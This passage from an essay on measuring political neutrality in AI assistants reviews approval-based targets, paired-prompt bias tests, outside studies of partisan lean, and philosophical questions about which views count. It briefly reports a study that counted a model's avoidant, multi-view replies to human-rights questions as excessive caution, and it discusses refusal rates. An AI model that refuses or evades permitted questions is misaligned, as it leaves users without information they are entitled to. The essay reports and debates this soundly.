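A developer who maximised average approval would therefore give everyone the one-sided answer. If the two sides were equal in number, the balanced response would have the higher average, at 0.69 compared with 0.61. The next table shows how the scores change with α when the split is 90 to 10.

| α | One-sided liberal | GPT, default | Balanced |
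|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.722 | 0.708 | 0.689 |
| 3 | 0.698 | 0.705 | 0.689 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.693 | 0.689 |
| infinity (worse-off side) | 0.470 | 0.600 | 0.680 |

With a moderate concern for inequality (α = 3), GPT's default response scores better than both the one-sided response and the balanced one, though it still leans towards the majority. Even at α = 10, the default and balanced responses score about the same. Raising α gives more weight to the conservative users' low scores, but there are few of these users. Maximum equal approval removes the effect of group size by scoring each side as a unit.

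Whether a group's size should have no effect is a moral question. Stray and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules people would choose if they did not know what position in society they would occupy. Somebody who might end up in the 10% has reason to choose a rule that protects that group. Other theorists object that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality between them. Stray and colleagues answer that the weaker side is often the smaller one, which their rule helps, and that opponents usually disagree about which side is weaker. They accept that one side's approval should perhaps count for more in some conflicts, and leave those cases to later work.

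Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) brought this approach to the field in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They trained a model to write statements that a small group could agree on. Groups of four or five people in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. The model drafted 16 statements, a reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, and a welfare function combined these predictions to select one. Participants preferred the selected statements to the best human-written opinion in more than 65% of comparisons.

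The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference to the average agreement in a group or to the agreement of its least satisfied member. This is likely because all the drafts were attempts at consensus, so the functions would have ranked them similarly. In PARETO, some candidates are openly one-sided, and the choice of function matters a great deal if one side of the population also far outnumbers the other.

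Bakker and colleagues were also looking for something different from a neutral answer, as one of their examples shows. When three people were asked whether to lower speed limits, two were broadly content with the present limits and the third wanted lower ones because of pollution and road deaths. The model's statement described the limits as appropriate and recommended better enforcement and education about fuel and pollution. It included some of the third person's reasons but not her conclusion. This may be a sensible decision for a group that has to act together, but it leaves out one of the positions that a user would need to know to understand what people think about speed limits. Group members were more likely to disagree with the model's statements when it hadn't seen their opinions, so the method depends on whose opinions the model is given.

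### Approval scores that don't mean the same thing

Every rule of this kind depends on scores from different people being comparable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that they may not be. Maximum equal approval is sensitive to differences in how the two sides score. Suppose that everyone on the liberal side rated every response 0.10 lower, perhaps because they distrust AI in general. The balanced response would then score 0.68 with conservatives and 0.59 with liberals, and GPT's default would score 0.60 and 0.62. The rule would now pick GPT's default, because its gap is smaller and no other response scores higher with both sides. Liberals already preferred that response to the balanced one, while conservatives liked it less.

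A faction could produce the same shift on purpose by withholding approval. Participants in PARETO had no reason to do this because their ratings did not affect any assistant, but activists would have a reason if a company trained its assistant on such ratings.

In Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains that the algorithm estimates how far a note leans to one side, separates out the approval that this leaning explains, and uses the remaining approval to measure agreement across the divide. X shows a note publicly only if that measure is high enough.

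Some notes win this approval and later lose it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reran the selection algorithm without potentially polarised ratings. The estimated helpfulness of notes that had disappeared rose substantially, while that of stable notes fell slightly, so partisan ratings seem to help remove notes. These ratings may be honest objections to poor notes or attempts to suppress good ones, and a rule based on approval treats both the same way.

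### Approval is not accuracy

The most obvious objection to this target is that people can approve of falsehoods and reject truths. The best evidence for this comes from Community Notes. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign organisation, on notes that corrected election misinformation. Of the notes that the report judged accurate, 74% never gained enough agreement for X to publish them. By contrast, *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that notes about fraud, such as fake cryptocurrency giveaways, easily win approval from both sides. Agreement is therefore a decent sign of accuracy when neither side has a political stake in the topic, but a poor one when a fact embarrasses one side.

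Seeking approval from opposing sides could work less well for an assistant than for Community Notes. When a note doesn't win approval from both sides, X doesn't show it, so readers miss a correction but see no new error. An assistant has to give some answer, and if one side rejects a true statement, a hedged version may well get more equal approval.

Stray and colleagues reply that each side checks the other. One side will object if the answer makes its case badly, and the other will object if the answer makes that case with misleading claims. An answer that avoids both objections should contain the strongest honest arguments available. They also suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to believe, which would mean that few public controversies are free of values.

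The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that readers can recognise a misleading claim and will object to it even when it helps their side. PARETO can't confirm this, because Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values and did not measure whether the responses were accurate. A language model sorted participants' comments on the responses they liked by the reasons given. For balanced responses, 88% of these comments praised a respectful tone and 66% praised the balance, but only 13% mentioned factual accuracy, compared with 24% for the default responses. These figures are not reassuring, although readers may take accuracy for granted and comment on what stands out.

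The study is narrower than the original plan. In the research proposal *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), Stray intended to test factual questions with a clear answer and to measure people's opinions before and after they read a response. Measuring opinions would show whether balanced answers move people towards the side with better evidence. Stray and colleagues now describe both matters as open empirical questions.

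It is also unclear how the rule should treat settled facts. Stray thinks an assistant doesn't need to hedge constantly when someone asks about the shape of the earth, but if the user believes the earth is flat, it should include the best case for that belief and trust that the better arguments will persuade the user. A simpler policy is to apply the rule only to questions with several reasonable answers, and not to those with a correct one. This reduces the problem, but somebody then has to decide which questions have a correct answer.

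### What the balanced format and the American setting leave open

The prompt for the default responses asked only for a 150-word reply to the question. For the balanced response, GPT-5.4 first wrote the case for each side and then followed a four-paragraph template. The template or the extra step might therefore explain part of the difference in approval. Stray and colleagues accept that the comparison is unequal. They present the balanced response as a demonstration of how much approval is achievable, not as a rival product.

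There is some evidence that the template alone did not win readers over. Among responses that participants disliked, they criticised the clarity of balanced ones twice as often as that of defaults (20% to 10%). Only GPT-5.4 wrote balanced responses, so nobody knows whether Claude or Grok would do as well with the same instructions. The study also provides little evidence about long conversations, in which a user can push back and ask the assistant what it really thinks, though loaded prompts lowered approval even in a single exchange.

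The restriction to American politics is more serious because Stray says the definition works for any political conflict in any language. Stray and colleagues would like others to test it abroad. The nearest existing work uses a related rule, max-min agreement, which ranks statements by the rate of agreement in the group that agrees least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes a project that used this rule with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. But peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for common ground, and the project concerned statements that people could agree on, so it can't show how two hostile publics would rate an assistant's answers.

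Stray expects much lower approval in such conflicts. He guesses that the best available answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20% of each side. He would still make it the default, because any other answer would split approval less evenly or be less popular with both sides. But trust was the original reason for this target, and an answer that leaves 80% of each side dissatisfied is unlikely to preserve it.

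## Treating opposing requests alike

When a dispute is so bitter that there is no answer both sides approve of, an assistant can still give each side the same quality of help. If a cyclist asks for a letter in favour of car-free streets and a driver asks for a letter against them, both should get a well-argued letter. Anthropic's even-handedness target concerns this kind of conduct. An evaluator can compare what the assistant does for each side without knowing how many people hold either view or whether they like the result.

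Developers have practical and moral reasons to prefer this target. They can check every new model before release without recruiting thousands of raters. Anthropic also argues that a model fails to respect users' independence if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with the other. An even-handed assistant makes the best case for whichever view the user asks about and lets her draw her own conclusion.

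### Rules set by developers and the US government

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's public framework for model behaviour. A model should follow OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*). The principle that covers politics is "Seek the truth together", which OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) summarises as keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control.

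The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules in one edition of the spec. They include "Assume an objective point of view", which describes the default response, and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", which applies when a user wants a particular side presented. Both are user-level rules, so a user can override them.

Claude's constitution includes even-handedness as a principle, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had already specified in 2025 that Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. When asked, it should make the best case for most viewpoints in terms their supporters would recognise, as in Caplan's ideological Turing test. Businesses that build on Claude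 can configure it to reflect their own views instead.

The US government has made neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23, sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

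The rule for developers concerns intent and disclosure, and neither is easy to judge from a model's replies. A model may lean to one side because of the text it was trained on, without anyone intending it. A test can detect the lean but not its cause.

The White House budget office issued the guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), in December 2025. Agencies must write both principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. Vendors must supply a usage policy, documentation of the model, user guides and a way to report violations. An agency that wants more evidence can request the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. The memo sets no pass mark, so each agency has to decide what result is good enough.

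### Anthropic's paired prompts

In a paired-prompt test, the evaluator sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and compares the replies. A pair about car-free streets might ask for one persuasive essay on why a city needs more of them and another on why it should stop closing streets to cars. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Anthropic's version has 1,350 pairs, covering nine kinds of task on 150 topics, including essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence.

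A model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates the replies on three criteria:

- *Even-handedness*: whether both replies are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- *Opposing perspectives*: whether a reply acknowledges the other side's arguments.
- *Refusals*: whether the model declines the request.

In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their *system prompts*, the standing instructions a company puts before every conversation, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change the result, so GPT-5's score may not reflect what ChatGPT's users see.

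A high score for opposing perspectives is harder to interpret, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want objections in it. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of replies, compared with 31% to 35% for Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4. Refusals were uncommon, ranging from nearly none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

On some tasks, even-handedness also conflicts with accuracy. For example, a user might ask what research supports a position. If most of the research supports one side, a model can't offer equally strong evidence for both without misleading someone. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate, so Claude's best replies to two opposing requests of this kind might score lower on even-handedness.

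In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If these are shares of 1,350 pairs, chance would typically move each score by about 0.6 percentage points. The test can therefore hardly distinguish the two models from each other or from their predecessors.

To check the grader, Anthropic had other models rate some of the same replies. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 about even-handedness 94% of the time and with GPT-5 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human raters agreed only 85% of the time. These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. The six models' scores average about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on

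0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of them. The model graders were clearly better than that. The people were only slightly better, although they may have rated a different mix of pairs. If people often disagree about which pairs are even-handed, a consistent model grader is applying just one interpretation of the rule.

Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave each model. For even-handedness, the correlation was above 0.99 between the two Claude graders and 0.86 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. With so few models, two graders can reach a high correlation largely by agreeing that Llama 4 is far behind the rest.

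### OpenAI's five axes of bias

OpenAI's test has about 500 prompts, with five on each of 100 topics. Their wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral prompt about the US border, the user asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative one, the user claims that the country is being invaded and asks why the government doesn't send in the military.

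A version of GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five kinds of bias:

- *User invalidation*: dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts.
- *User escalation*: repeating and amplifying the user's slant.
- *Personal political expression*: presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- *Asymmetric coverage*: favouring one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for just one.
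- *Political refusals*: declining to answer without a valid reason.

Anthropic's grader compares the replies to two mirrored requests, while OpenAI's grader checks each reply against a written standard. OpenAI's method can therefore catch a model that takes sides on a neutral question, which Anthropic's may miss.

OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation. The two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than the earlier models. The older models' worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so a 30% reduction from that level is only 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. Even the ideal replies that OpenAI wrote as a reference scored above zero, so strict grading may account for part of the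 remaining score.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The denominator includes every recipe, translation and piece of computer code. What a politically interested user needs to know is

bias rate in political responses = bias rate in all responses / share of responses that are political

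The estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1% of political responses if 1% of all responses were political, and in up to 10% if only 0.1% were. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely people send politically slanted queries.

### What outside tests found

In a study released in May 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 people in the United States to judge the slant of the responses. Harrison reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that, on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies.

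People perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. They found Google's and DeepSeek's models close to neutral on average. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people trusted the responses more and rated their quality higher. Hall cautions that people may perceive a factually wrong response as neutral and an accurate one as slanted.

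The Washington Post's June 2026 test produced harsher results. Its reporters turned personalization off and asked six models to answer political questions in 30 words, and a reporter scored whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The table takes the shares from Business Today and the model names from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The last column is the left-only share minus the right-only share.

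| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only | Net lean to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% | 77 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 43 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% | 7 points |

Grok and Gemini have the same net lean, but only Gemini usually presented both sides. About three-quarters of Grok's answers were one-sided, and the side depended on the topic. OpenAI's single right-only answer is reported as 3%, which implies about 30 questions. Grok's lean to the left therefore amounts to about two answers, while GPT-5.5's is far too large to be chance.

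The Decoder objects that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, because some of the right-leaning positions tested conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. A one-sided answer may be accurate on those topics. But this can't explain the whole result, because the test also covered value disputes such as the death penalty, which both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against.

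A study of the 2026 Swedish election reached a milder conclusion. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts, on each of 107 policy proposals. Each request came in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which makes

107 × 77 × 3 × 6 = 148,302

requests in Swedish. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how far each text was for or against the proposal.

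When requests were neutral, GPT wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok did so on nine, and on 50 it mostly wrote texts that argued only for the proposal. Grok also took more conservative positions than the other models on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (for), it scored 1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged about 0.

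The researchers found no significant preference for any party. All six models were nominally closest to the Social Democrats, but this may be weak evidence of the models' politics. The researchers coded each party's position on an issue as −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that scored 0 on every issue would be closest to the party with the least firm positions. GPT's profile is not far from all zeros. Mongolia did well at population matching for a similar reason.

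The positive and negative requests provide an outside check on even-handedness. When asked to, the models argued against a proposal in 97% to 99% of cases, but for one in only 83% to 93%. The proposals come from both left and right, so this gap isn't a party bias. But it could look like one in a paired-prompt test where one side usually supports a change and the other opposes it.

### Why the tests disagree

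OpenAI's models look nearly unbiased in some of these tests and very biased in others.

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT traffic | Under 0.01% of all responses show signs of bias |
| Anthropic, 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% for even-handedness |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025 | OpenAI's models together | Strongest perceived left slant of eight companies |
| Washington Post, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 80% of answers only left-leaning |
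| Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026 | GPT Chat Latest | Mostly neutral texts on 77 of 107 issues |

GPT's default responses also pleased liberals more than conservatives in PARETO. Changes between versions may explain some of the disagreement, but the tests also measure different things.

A paired-prompt test mostly measures how an assistant responds when the user has named a side, while the other tests in the table concentrate on requests where the user hasn't. An assistant that writes equally good letters for the cyclist and the driver, but tells everyone who asks for advice to support the car-free plan, would do very well on paired letters and look one-sided in the Washington Post's test. This plausibly explains why Claude models score about 95% on Anthropic's test while Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments on 43% of the Post's questions. Anthropic's test includes some direct requests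 for the model's opinion, but they are only one part of it. Anthropic also trains Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative, and the outside tests come closer to measuring that.

The 30-word limit may also make a model drop a qualification that it would usually add after stating a position. But both sides of most disputes fit into 30 words, as Gemini's answers show, so the limit doesn't force a model to choose one. The Post's test is good evidence of what models keep when space is short, but weaker evidence about the longer replies that people usually get. The Swedish study also limited length. It cut texts off at 1,024 tokens, although one task asked for 1,000 words, so the grader may never have seen objections that would have come near the end.

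Small differences in wording can decide the result. The Swedish study's example of a neutral request is one for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites one side of the argument. No model argued mostly against any of the 107 proposals in this condition. The five models other than Grok even leaned towards both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, two proposals that Bruinsma and colleagues describe as pointing in opposite directions. These texts probably show more about how readily a model goes along with a request than about what it would say unprompted.

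A model may write balanced essays on every issue and still name a party when a voter insists on one. Researchers in Denmark tested popular models with a candidate questionnaire from the 2022 Danish election. All the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

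A test that counts several faults together will report more failures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. An answer with perfectly balanced arguments and one poor source would count towards the 90%, so this figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.01% as an estimate of political bias.

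One test used members of the public as graders, another used a reporter, and the rest used language models. Model graders can have a political skew. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19% of far-left content but only 2% of far-right content. A grader that made these errors would exaggerate a lean to the left. This is less of a problem for the Swedish study because its grader judged whether a text was for or against a proposal, without placing it on the left or right. However, the researchers have not finished checking its ratings against human ones.

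### Developers grading their own models

The companies that publish the most favourable results also wrote the prompts, defined bias and supplied the grader. Government buyers may rely on those results. Hickok (2026) criticises the US guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Anthropic replies that anyone can repeat its test, since it has released the prompts and the grader's instructions. It has also corrected a published figure, raising Sonnet 4.5's score for opposing perspectives from 28% to 35%. Two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude on the test, which is some evidence against crude favouritism. OpenAI's post describes its axes and gives sample prompts and simplified grading instructions, which help others build a similar test. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%, because it comes from private conversations.

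Publishing a test's methods lets others find mistakes in it, but doesn't show whether it measures the right thing. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed and evaluates it by the same idea of even-handedness, so a high score mainly shows that the training achieved its aim. Publishing the prompts also makes it easier for any company to train its models to do well on them. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures might give quite different results. In April 2026 it said it was working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations.

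Instead of relying on a vendor's score, a government agency could run Anthropic's prompts on the exact product it plans to buy, including the system prompt, and have people from both parties rate a sample of the replies. It would also need to add its own neutral questions, because the mirrored requests show little about what the product tells someone who hasn't taken a side.

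## Who decides which views and which people count

Before running a paired-prompt test, someone has to decide which requests are opposites. The other targets require similar decisions. For coverage, the evaluator decides which answers count as reasonable, and for steering, which perspectives users may request. Population matching requires choosing a population, and equal approval requires choosing two sides. Two evaluators who share a target can still reach opposite verdicts on the same reply if they make these choices differently.

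### Two tests in one definition

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it passes either of two tests, evidence or popularity, which can give opposite results. Suppose a city asks whether to close its high street to cars, and residents hold the four positions below. On a dozen similar streets, shop takings barely changed after cars were banned, while early trials of a permit scheme look promising but prove little.

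| Position | Support | Evidence test | Popularity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close it, because clean air matters most | 44% | doesn't apply | passes |
| Keep it open, because closures halve shops' takings | 40% | fails | passes |
| Keep it open, because access matters most | 15% | doesn't apply | passes |
| Sell a limited number of daily permits to drive there | 1% | passes | fails |

Under the current definition, all four positions belong in the window, including the one based on a widespread error. If an answer had to pass both the evidence test and the popularity test, the window would be empty. Using only the evidence test would leave just the permits, because no study can establish that clean air matters more than access. The popularity test alone would keep the mistaken position and exclude the permits, though their support may be low only because few residents have heard of them.

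Records from other streets don't prove conclusively what will happen on this one, which weakens the argument that the error falls outside the definition because it contradicts a correct answer. The top-down restrictions that Sorensen and colleagues allow could remove the error, but someone would still have to judge the evidence.

They also suggest polling people twice, first to collect their answers and then to ask which of those answers are reasonable. This would help get the permits counted, because a resident who had never thought of them might still call the idea reasonable. It would do little to keep the error out, since people tend to consider their own beliefs reasonable. OvertonBench doesn't include this second step. Its participants voted on whether they agreed with each other's statements, which is a stricter test than whether they found them reasonable.

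### Rawls on fair terms between citizens

Rawls used "reasonable" in a different sense. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could live under the same laws. He called citizens reasonable if they propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them as long as others do. They must also accept that people who think carefully and in good faith will still disagree, because evidence is hard to weigh and people's experiences differ.

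By this standard, the resident who is wrong about shops' takings is reasonable if she wants a rule that is fair to her neighbours. A proposal to ban one ethnic group from the high street would be unreasonable even if 40% of residents supported it. Rawls's test thus excludes some positions that pass the popularity test, but it does not exclude views based on honest factual mistakes.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues use Rawls's term "reasonable pluralism" for replies that present all reasonable viewpoints, and describe it as closely related to Overton pluralism. The two are less closely related than the shared word suggests, because Rawls's idea of fairness doesn't depend on how many people hold a view. Fisher and colleagues also note that Rawls left "reasonable" vague on purpose, so a developer who adopted his test would still have to decide what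 counts as reasonable.

Rawls was concerned with laws that the state enforces, whereas an assistant's reply doesn't force anyone to do anything. A student may need an accurate account of an illiberal movement that no reasonable citizen would join. Rawls's test is therefore more useful for deciding which positions an assistant should present as fair options than which ones it may describe.

### False balance on a question of fact and value

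A reply that gives each of the four positions a paragraph of equal length suggests they are equally credible. This is false balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism". The high street case is a good test of possible remedies because it involves both a factual dispute about takings and a conflict between clean air and access.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty behind each view. Many people believe the claim about takings, but the evidence is against it, so a reply that reported only the 40% would make the error look credible. It would be better to say that 40% of residents oppose the closure because they expect takings to halve, and that takings barely changed on similar streets. This requires a good poll and a model that can judge how certain it should be, and Sorensen and colleagues said in 2024 that models struggled to make that judgement.

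Weighting views by prevalence, as one version of the OvertonScore does, reduces false balance only when few people believe the falsehood. Here it makes the problem worse, because a reply that left out the error would lose 0.40 of its score, while one that left out the permits would lose 0.01. Training a model to maximise this score would reward it for including the error.

Evaluators can also limit the target to questions of value, as Stray and colleagues did for PARETO. But questions rarely divide neatly into those about values and those about facts. Poole-Dayan and colleagues looked for questions about values that factual recall couldn't settle, but their set includes tariffs, and people's positions on tariffs depend partly on who they think ends up paying. Fisher and colleagues give "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as an example of a question that fixed rules handle badly,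 because people would classify it differently.

Separating the claims within a question is more practical. The assistant can correct the claim about takings and then present clean air, access and shopkeepers' livelihoods as competing priorities. However, residents who still expect takings to halve might rate this reply 2 out of 5 for representing them, and OvertonBench would count their viewpoint as not covered. An accurate reply could then score lower than one that repeated the mistake. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to mark the viewpoints that rest on false claims before calculating the score.

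### Limits on the perspectives a user may request

Steering needs limits too. Sorensen and colleagues want models to adopt many perspectives within an acceptable range, but they admit that any list of permitted perspectives may be subjective or arbitrary.

These limits can reasonably be wider than the window for a default response. A user who asks for the best case for restoring the monarchy knows she is getting one side, while someone who asks an open question about the constitution may assume that every option in the reply is a serious one. Low support for a view is therefore a poor reason to refuse a request for it, and likely harm is a better one. Developers also have to apply the limits evenly. Fisher and colleagues point out that refusing only one side's requests makes the whole system biased.

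Models already have limits on the views they express, whether or not anyone chose those limits. *POW* (2025) gave various models tasks that revealed a stance indirectly, then mapped the positions they would express using the Political Compass Test, which places views on one axis from left to right and another from authoritarian to liberal. Some models expressed a wider range of views than others, but most seemed unable or unwilling to express the views of the authoritarian left or the liberal right. The liberal right, which combines free markets with personal freedom, is not a fringe position, since parties with roughly that outlook sit in several European parliaments.

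*POW* suggests that providers may regard the missing positions as too radical. That is possible, but a test of what models write can't show whether anyone intended the omission, just as it can't for other political leanings.

### If complete neutrality is impossible

Calling for neutral assistants, as the US order on federal purchases does, doesn't remove these choices. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible because even silence helps one side, the middle position is still a position, and a policy of neutrality itself favours people who value tolerance and civility. They also argue that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden.

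These arguments are stronger against some kinds of neutrality than others. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. He considered neutrality of effect impossible, since schools and other institutions favour some outlooks over others. The same is surely true of an assistant that millions of people consult, because even a fair list of positions will persuade people of some of them. A developer has more control over its aims and can at least decide not to favour a side. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that some narrower forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

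Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, they propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | The reply may confuse users or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Long replies and false balance |
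| Output transparency | It labels a biased reply as biased | The reply can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | Replies don't fit individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leanings | It may reinforce them |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's leanings | Informed users can still be swayed |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many assistants with different leanings compete | Users face contradictory answers |

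The drawbacks are supported mainly by argument rather than experimental results. *Embracing Contradiction* says that the study demonstrated measurable trade-offs between the techniques, but the experiment mostly recorded which technique each model used on different kinds of question.

To run the evaluation, Fisher and colleagues first had to decide which technique suited each question, a choice they describe as subjective. They decided that questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights needed direct answers. GPT-4o answered 65% of these directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69% and avoided another 17%, which they treat as excessive caution. Yet the declaration includes a right to paid holidays, and many voters would dispute that this is a universal right. On such questions, Claude's replies may reflect a wider range of views as reasonable than the researchers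 accepted.

Elsewhere, the paper treats a broad range of views as worth presenting. When users asked about political conspiracy theories in good faith, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 82% of the time, and the paper counts this in its favour. GPT-4o also classified all the replies, including its own, and agreement in a small human check was only 75%. The experiment is more reliable as evidence that models behave differently than as a ranking of their behaviour.

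### Publics, experts, developers and governments

The public has the strongest claim to decide which views count when a dispute is about priorities. A survey such as OvertonBench takes its viewpoints from participants, but it can miss good arguments that few people have heard.

Public debates are another source of views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada et al., 2026) presents PluralEval, which breaks comments into claims and checks how many of them a reply covers. Nie and colleagues took opinions from Kialo, a website that arranges the arguments for and against a claim in a tree, and combined them with discussions from Reddit. An argument can appear in such a collection because one person made it well. But people choose whether to post on these sites, so the collections can't show how many people in any country hold a view.

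Experts are better placed to judge how closures affect shops' takings, but they have no special authority on how much clean air is worth to someone who can no longer reach her doctor by car. Sorensen and colleagues add that expert judgments may be hard to collect for a large number of questions.

Another approach includes the views of the people a decision affects. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, define "legitimate stakeholders" as groups for whom the decision materially affects welfare, rights, institutional role, domain authority or duty to answer for the outcome. Wheelchair users would count even if they were 1% of residents, so this definition protects some groups that a minimum level of support would exclude. However, it provides no way to weigh those groups against everyone else, and nearly every resident can claim that a street closure affects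 them somehow.

In practice, developers make most of these decisions. Bao and colleagues argue that training a large model takes computing power, data and institutional authority that few organisations have, so those organisations have disproportionate influence over whose preferences count. Fisher and colleagues doubt that self-regulation is enough, because developers' incentives may conflict with the public good. They propose a *political nutrition label* that would describe a system's leanings and their likely sources, including who developed and evaluated it. Each country and language might need its own label. The label could state whose views defined the window and which views the developer excluded, although Fisher and colleagues leave open who should decide what it includes.

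Governments can force companies to disclose such things, and voters can remove a government that abuses the power. But a government is also a party to many of these disputes, which is a good reason not to let it choose the permitted views. In the United States, the First Amendment may also prevent it from doing so, since courts have treated companies' content moderation decisions as protected speech. Fisher and colleagues favour laws that promote competition and transparency.

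The four groups can divide the decision among them. Experts can assess the factual claims, surveys can establish which priorities people hold, and a law can require developers to publish their exclusions. The hardest cases are those where people disagree about whether a claim is factual. Bao and colleagues would refer unresolved cases to "accountable governance", but someone would still have to decide which institution that is.

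### Whose window the scores describe

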